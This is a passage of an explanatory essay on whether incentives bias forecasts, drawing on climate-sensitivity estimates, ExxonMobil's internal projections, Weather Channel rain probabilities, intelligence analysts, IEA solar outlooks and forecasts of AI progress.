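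With so few revisions, Nordhaus's test could easily miss slow learning. It also can't detect slow learning when a range stays fixed, because there are no revisions to correlate, however much the evidence shifts. Climate models changed enormously from 1979 to 2001, but the range stayed at 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues noticed this in 1998, in *Anchoring devices in science for policy*. By "anchoring" they meant something more social than the psychological tendency to stay too close to a number heard earlier. A stable range gave modellers, policy advisers and governments a common reference, and scientists kept the range by adjusting what its numbers meant. Charney's panel had called its margin of 1.5 °C a "probable error", which in strict statistical use gives the true value only an even chance of being inside the range. In 2013 the IPCC gave the same range a probability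 of at least 66%. Scientists had become more confident, but a reader who looked only at the range would have thought they had learned nothing.

Anchoring makes an estimate too low when the evidence points above the anchor and too high when it points below. To find out which happened, we have to compare the published estimate with the evidence available at the time.

Of all the cases, the 1990 IPCC report looks most like scientists avoiding an alarming answer. According to its summary, the models gave sensitivities from 1.9 to 5.2 °C, with most results close to 4 °C. The IPCC nevertheless kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, which was lower at both ends, and chose a best estimate of 2.5 °C, well below most of the models' results.

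The report gave two reasons for choosing a sensitivity of 2.5 °C. Some newer models with more detailed clouds had produced lower sensitivities, and the world had warmed less over the previous century than a high sensitivity seemed to imply. The second reason was mistaken because the calculation left out the cooling effect of aerosols. With that cooling included, the same observed warming implies a higher sensitivity. An error in the physics could therefore have led scientists to 2.5 °C without any wish to seem moderate.

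The 1995 report is harder to excuse in this way, because the IPCC by then included aerosols in its projections but kept the best estimate at 2.5 °C. The IPCC may have been slow to act on the new evidence, or it may have thought that other uncertainties outweighed it. We can't tell which from the unchanged estimate alone, but it helped make the 1995 temperature projection too low.

### Data for a test of climate projections

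The method of Elliott and colleagues can at least be tried on the 17 temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored. Between eight and 11 of them were too warm, which implies that c, the weight scientists gave to overstating warming relative to understating it, was between about 0.5 and 1.1. On this count, they treated overstating warming as about as bad as understating it, or perhaps less bad. Allowing for the difference between air and water temperatures could reduce the number that were too warm to six, which would raise c to about 1.8.

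These figures are very uncertain. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the share would be about 0.12. If they carry only as much information as four independent errors, it is about 0.25, and even a c of 3 is compatible with any of the counts. The projections also come from different people, who may not have feared the same thing.

A better test would use many short forecasts by one group. For more than two decades, for example, Britain's Met Office has forecast the global temperature of the coming year. That record is long enough for a rough estimate of c, and the forecasters see each error before they make the next forecast. But an annual forecast depends largely on El Niño, and few people would call a scientist alarmist for predicting a warm year. Finding no deliberate caution in annual forecasts would therefore be weak evidence that a projection for 2100 had none.

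For longer projections, the evaluator would need the scientists' stated range to check whether their underestimates grew with their uncertainty. She would also need a record of what they knew when they published, including the temperature data available then. Capistrán makes this point about inflation data, which statisticians revise for years. Researchers also revise temperature records, as they did to correct for the switch from ship to buoy measurements.

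A researcher testing for deliberate caution should rerun the old calculation with any known mistakes corrected. If those mistakes account for the whole shortfall, there is no need to assume that the scientists were timid. For example, an incorrect value for the viscosity of air explains most of the shortfall in Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge. If a shortfall remains, and it is largest where the scientists' stated uncertainty was largest, deliberate caution becomes more plausible, though an undiscovered mistake could produce the same pattern.

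Drafts could provide more direct evidence. After finishing a report, the IPCC releases the earlier drafts and the reviewers' comments. The scientific evidence changes relatively little between the last drafts and the final version, so a researcher could check whether estimates tended to become milder over that period and whether the comments gave a scientific reason. This check would miss any estimates that authors softened before they wrote the first draft.

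Private estimates would fill that gap. Before a report is written, an independent body could ask each author for a central estimate and a range, and keep the answers sealed until after publication. If the authors privately expected 0.20 °C per decade with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the report said 0.18, they would have seen a 34% chance of warming below the published figure. The implied c is 0.66 ÷ 0.34, or about 1.9. Researchers could calculate this without waiting decades for the outcome, and a mistake in the science would not affect the result, because it would lower the private and published figures alike. The main danger is that authors who knew about the comparison might make their private answers more cautious too.

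## What records from other fields show about incentives and forecast errors

Sealed private estimates would show directly whether climate scientists shade their projections, but nobody has collected them. A substitute is to compare forecasters who predict the same thing under different incentives. Suppose the world warms by 0.23 °C per decade and every scientist expects 0.20, because all their models leave out the same process. A company's scientists have no reason to hold back and report 0.20 to their managers. Academics who fear being called alarmist publish 0.166. The errors are

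0.200 − 0.23 = −0.030 for the company, and
0.166 − 0.23 = −0.064 for the academics.

Each record alone appears to show a conservative bias. Subtracting one record's error from the other's removes the effects of the missing process and of any El Niño years that affected both, leaving 0.034, the amount by which the academics lowered their forecasts. The observed warming also cancels, so the comparison can be made before the outcome is known.

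It can't detect shading that both groups share. Any other difference between the groups, such as in skill, data or the exact question they answered, also gets counted as an effect of incentives. Real cases rarely come close to the ideal, but one of the better ones concerns global temperature.

### ExxonMobil's projections

An oil company has little reason to exaggerate global warming, especially in memos to its own managers. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected 16 temperature projections that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. They scored these much as Hausfather and colleagues had scored academic projections.

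The company's projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade (±0.04), compared with 0.19 (±0.03) for 18 academic and government projections. Ten of the company's 16 projections were consistent with the warming that followed, two were too warm and four were too cool. The company's average skill score was 67%, compared with 69% for the academic and government projections.

If academics had been timid, their projections should have been lower than the company's. They were lower by 0.01 °C per decade. Treating the two averages as independent, the uncertainty in that difference is

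√(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05,

so the academics could have been anywhere from 0.06 lower to 0.04 higher. That is enough to rule out the idea that they routinely halved their estimates. It isn't enough to rule out the imaginary forecaster who believes 0.20 and publishes 0.166.

The two groups also overlapped. Eleven of the company's projections came from models that its scientists developed with academic co-authors, and four came from outside papers that the company's scientists discussed in internal reports. The academics and the company shared the projections from joint models, so if the academics were cautious, the company's projections were cautious too. Only one projection, from 1982, seems to have been Exxon's own work. It did well, with a skill score of 82%, but a single projection is a very small sample.

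Exxon's scientists passed alarming figures to their managers. The earliest projection in the set, which a company scientist took from an outside source and presented in 1977, overestimated warming so much that a prediction of no change would have been more accurate.

The company's incentives are much easier to see in its public statements. A 1988 internal memo included a proposal to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". By then the company's own scientists had been making predictions for two decades, with an average uncertainty of about 21%, close to the academics' 16%. Pressure evidently changed the company's statements about the science but had little effect on its scientists' numbers. NASA likewise became warier of press releases after the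 ozone scandal of 1992.

Supran and Oreskes have both given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, so they had a stake in showing that ExxonMobil knew a lot. But a close match between company and academic projections does not support Oreskes's other argument, that academics lean toward the less dramatic answer.

### A small chance of rain

Weather forecasters make thousands of predictions a year and learn the outcome within days, which avoids most of the statistical problems with climate projections. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 169,163 rain forecasts that the American broadcaster published for 42 places over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance of rain was 23%, and it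 rained 18% of the time.

The usual explanation is asymmetric loss. The statistician Nate Silver writes, in a book passage quoted by Econlib, that viewers curse a forecaster who fails to predict rain but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Bruce Rose of the Weather Channel told him that with a completely unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". The interviews with climate scientists contain no similar admission.

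The errors themselves fit the explanation less well. Suppose the broadcaster's cost is the squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry), and that this cost is w times higher on days when it rains. If the true probability is p, the best probability f to publish satisfies

f ÷ (1 − f) = w × p ÷ (1 − p).

Publishing a 20% chance of rain when the true chance is 5.5% implies a w of about 4.3. If the same w applied to 40% forecasts, it would have rained on only about 13% of those days. But same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, whereas a general fear of missing rain would have raised those too.

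Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, suggest that editing software was responsible. Forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", instead of typing in a probability, and a program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit it. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly equivalent. Both accounts may be right. A fault that overstates small chances of rain can go uncorrected for years if viewers never complain, whereas one that understated them would probably have been fixed quickly.

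The Weather Channel's record alone can't settle this, but the US government's National Weather Service forecasts the same rain without needing to keep an audience. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, compared the two and another company, CustomWeather, using 12.8 million forecasts for 734 weather stations. The table gives the average stated chance of rain minus its actual frequency, in percentage points. A positive number means the forecasts overstated the chance of rain on average.

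| Forecaster | Next day, October–March | Next day, April–September | Three days ahead, October–March | Three days ahead, April–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | −1.7 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| Weather Channel | +3.2 | +0.6 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| CustomWeather | −3.0 | −6.4 | −0.8 | −1.7 |

The Weather Channel's forecasts were 3 to 5 points wetter than the government's in every column, which fits the incentive explanation. But its forecasts for three days ahead were still too dry, just less so than the government's. Some of the gap is also an artefact of missing numbers. The government's website did not show chances of 0% and rarely showed 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted a missing number as zero, which made the government's forecasts look drier than they were. The two sets of forecasts also covered slightly different hours outside the eastern time zone.

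CustomWeather is a bigger problem for the incentive explanation, because it was a business and its next-day forecasts were the driest of all. But it sold forecasts to other companies, which may care less about unexpected rain spoiling an outing. It also had the harder task of forecasting for 24 hours instead of 12.

By then the Weather Channel's small probabilities had become more accurate, at least for forecasts made a day or more ahead. In regional tables from the same study, rain followed a "20%" forecast 17% of the time in *TWC Southeast* and 14% in *TWC East North Central*. These tables leave out same-day forecasts, which were the source of the earlier 5.5% figure.

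Local television stations may exaggerate the chance of rain more than the government or the Weather Channel does. According to Graph Paper Diaries' *the signal and the noise chapter 4* (2016), a summary of Silver's book, it rained 98% of the time after a "100%" forecast from the government, 92% after one from the Weather Channel and 68% after one from a local station. Either audience pressure or differences in skill could explain that ranking. In *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) compared a year of forecasts for Oklahoma City from the government and the main local media, and found no clear answer as to which was best.

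### Analysts who were surer than they admitted

Intelligence analysts face criticism for both false alarms and missed warnings. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The internal versions of their reports gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a one-in-ten chance that a country would start a war within six months.

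The outcome the analysts considered more likely happened in 94% of cases. Their average stated probability differed from the actual frequency of events by only about 0.6 percentage points, so they had no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate how often events would happen. But they were underconfident, and their probabilities were on average 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%.

Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of this by raising the odds to the power 2.2. A forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, which become

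3^2.2 ≈ 11 to 1, or about 92%.

After the results were rounded to the nearest value on the analysts' own scale, the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 12.7 points to 4.6.

Underconfidence is easy to confuse with a conservative bias. An underconfident analyst gives a 75% chance to a disaster that should get 90%, which understates the risk, but she also gives 25% to one that should get 10%, which overstates it. An IPCC author with the same habit would publish ranges that were too wide, but would have no reason to centre them too low.

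Mandel and Barnes propose that accountability made the analysts underconfident. The analysts had to defend each forecast to sceptical managers and knew that mistakes on important subjects would have serious consequences. Two findings support this explanation. The analysts were underconfident by a median of 10.6 points on harder questions and 4.4 on easier ones, whereas in most other research harder questions make people overconfident. They were also more underconfident about questions that mattered more to policymakers. They rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply playing safe.

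Mandel and Barnes compare the intelligence analysts with the political experts in a well-known study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Those experts knew their forecasts would be anonymous, and they were overconfident. The contrast fits the theory, but the two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is much weaker than the one for rain forecasts. Intelligence analysts also often forecast that nothing dramatic will happen, which is usually right. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts and no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy. In the first study, about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were too vague to score, and leaving them out may make the analysts look slightly better than they were.

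### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrial countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis, repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2010, the central scenario of its *World Energy Outlook* projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. The world reached that total around the start of 2015. Later editions started from higher totals, but for years they projected that annual installations would stay roughly level or grow slowly. Actual annual installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 400 in 2023.

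Critics suspect that institutional caution led the IEA to underestimate solar growth. The agency answers to governments, many of which have large fossil fuel industries, and a forecast of very rapid solar growth would once have looked naive. Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, published scenarios that came closer. Although each organisation leaned toward the answer that suited it, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of incentives, because Greenpeace was describing what governments could achieve if they tried, whereas the IEA's central scenario included only policies that governments had adopted or announced. Commercial analysts, whose clients lose money on errors in either direction, also often expected too little solar power.

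A fixed assumption about growth can produce the same record without any caution. Suppose the world installs 20 gigawatts this year and a model holds that rate constant for ten years, which adds 200 gigawatts. If installations instead grow by 30% a year, the ten-year total is

20 × (1.3 + 1.3² + … + 1.3¹⁰) ≈ 1,100 gigawatts,

more than five times as much. Next year the modellers start from 26 gigawatts, hold that constant, and are wrong by the same factor. They can update their data faithfully every year and never catch up. Panels also became cheaper as factories made more of them, so a model that assumed slow growth would also have assumed high prices, which then seemed to justify the slow growth.

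The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. This is a fair defence, and it applies equally to a climate projection whose emissions scenario didn't happen. Governments did adopt more support for solar power than they had announced in 2010. But they were adding such policies far more often than they removed them, so a scenario that held policies fixed was likely to be too low, and readers who took it for a best guess would be misled repeatedly. The defence also doesn't apply to the agency's five-year outlook for renewable energy, which it does call a forecast. In December 2022 it raised that forecast by almost 30% from the previous year's.

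Fixed assumptions explain the errors better than caution does. They account for the shape of the forecasts, a series of nearly flat lines that each start higher than the last, while caution accounts only for the lines being too low. Caution might still explain why the IEA kept those assumptions for so long after the pattern was obvious. In 2025 the agency lowered its forecast for renewable growth to 2030, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China, so its revisions are no longer all upward.

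### Progress in artificial intelligence

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have very different incentives. Heads of AI companies attract money and staff by promising rapid progress. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gain mainly from being accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored both groups and several others against 18 months of results.

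Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. For example, superforecasters expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. An AI-generated solution to one appeared in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

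The company leaders' optimism fits their incentives, though they also know more than outsiders because they see unreleased models. The superforecasters' errors are harder to explain by incentives, since superforecasters are rewarded for accuracy. If they still miss by the most, the cause is probably how they reason about growth.

Todd made the same mistake. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it reached 94% by September. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose some ability doubles every year on the old trend and every six months on the new one. After two years it has grown 4-fold or 16-fold, and a forecaster who takes the midpoint in doublings predicts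 8-fold. Her forecast is half the actual growth if the fast trend continues and double the actual growth if it doesn't. Her forecast was reasonable, and one outcome can't show that she was biased.

Nearly all of Todd's measures depend on the same burst of progress, so they provide far fewer independent tests than they seem to. His result also depends on which forecasts he counted. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had marked four of its five settled forecasts as misses by August 2026. Three of those misses were forecasts by company leaders who had expected too much. The site selects "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be the boldest.

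Even a very aggressive forecast can err in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described extremely fast AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described, an estimate they later raised to 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

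### Costly mistakes and fast growth

Forecast errors are lopsided in most of these fields, but not always in the same direction. The Weather Channel overstated the chance of bad weather, and the US central bank overpredicted inflation for nearly two decades. Both had audiences that would punish a missed warning. An incentive to avoid blame can therefore make forecasts either more or less alarming.

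Viewers can blame a television forecaster within hours when it rains unexpectedly. A climate scientist who projects too little warming for 2100 won't be alive when the error becomes clear, while critics can call her an alarmist as soon as she publishes a high projection. This difference makes a penalty on high projections more plausible for climate than it would seem from rain forecasts. But ExxonMobil's scientists, who could report to managers in private, made almost the same projections as academics who published theirs, so any effect on temperature projections was probably modest.

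Forecasts of solar power and AI show how easily people can underestimate fast growth without any incentive to do so. Forecasts of global temperature are much less prone to this error because temperature rises fairly steadily. Someone who had assumed that human-caused warming would continue at 0.20 °C per decade, when the true rate was 0.27, would be only 0.07 °C too low after ten years. Forecasts of ice-sheet loss are more vulnerable. If the ice sheets' contribution to sea level doubles every decade or two, as Hansen fears, projections that extend the current rate will fall further short each time, even if the scientists who make them aren't cautious.
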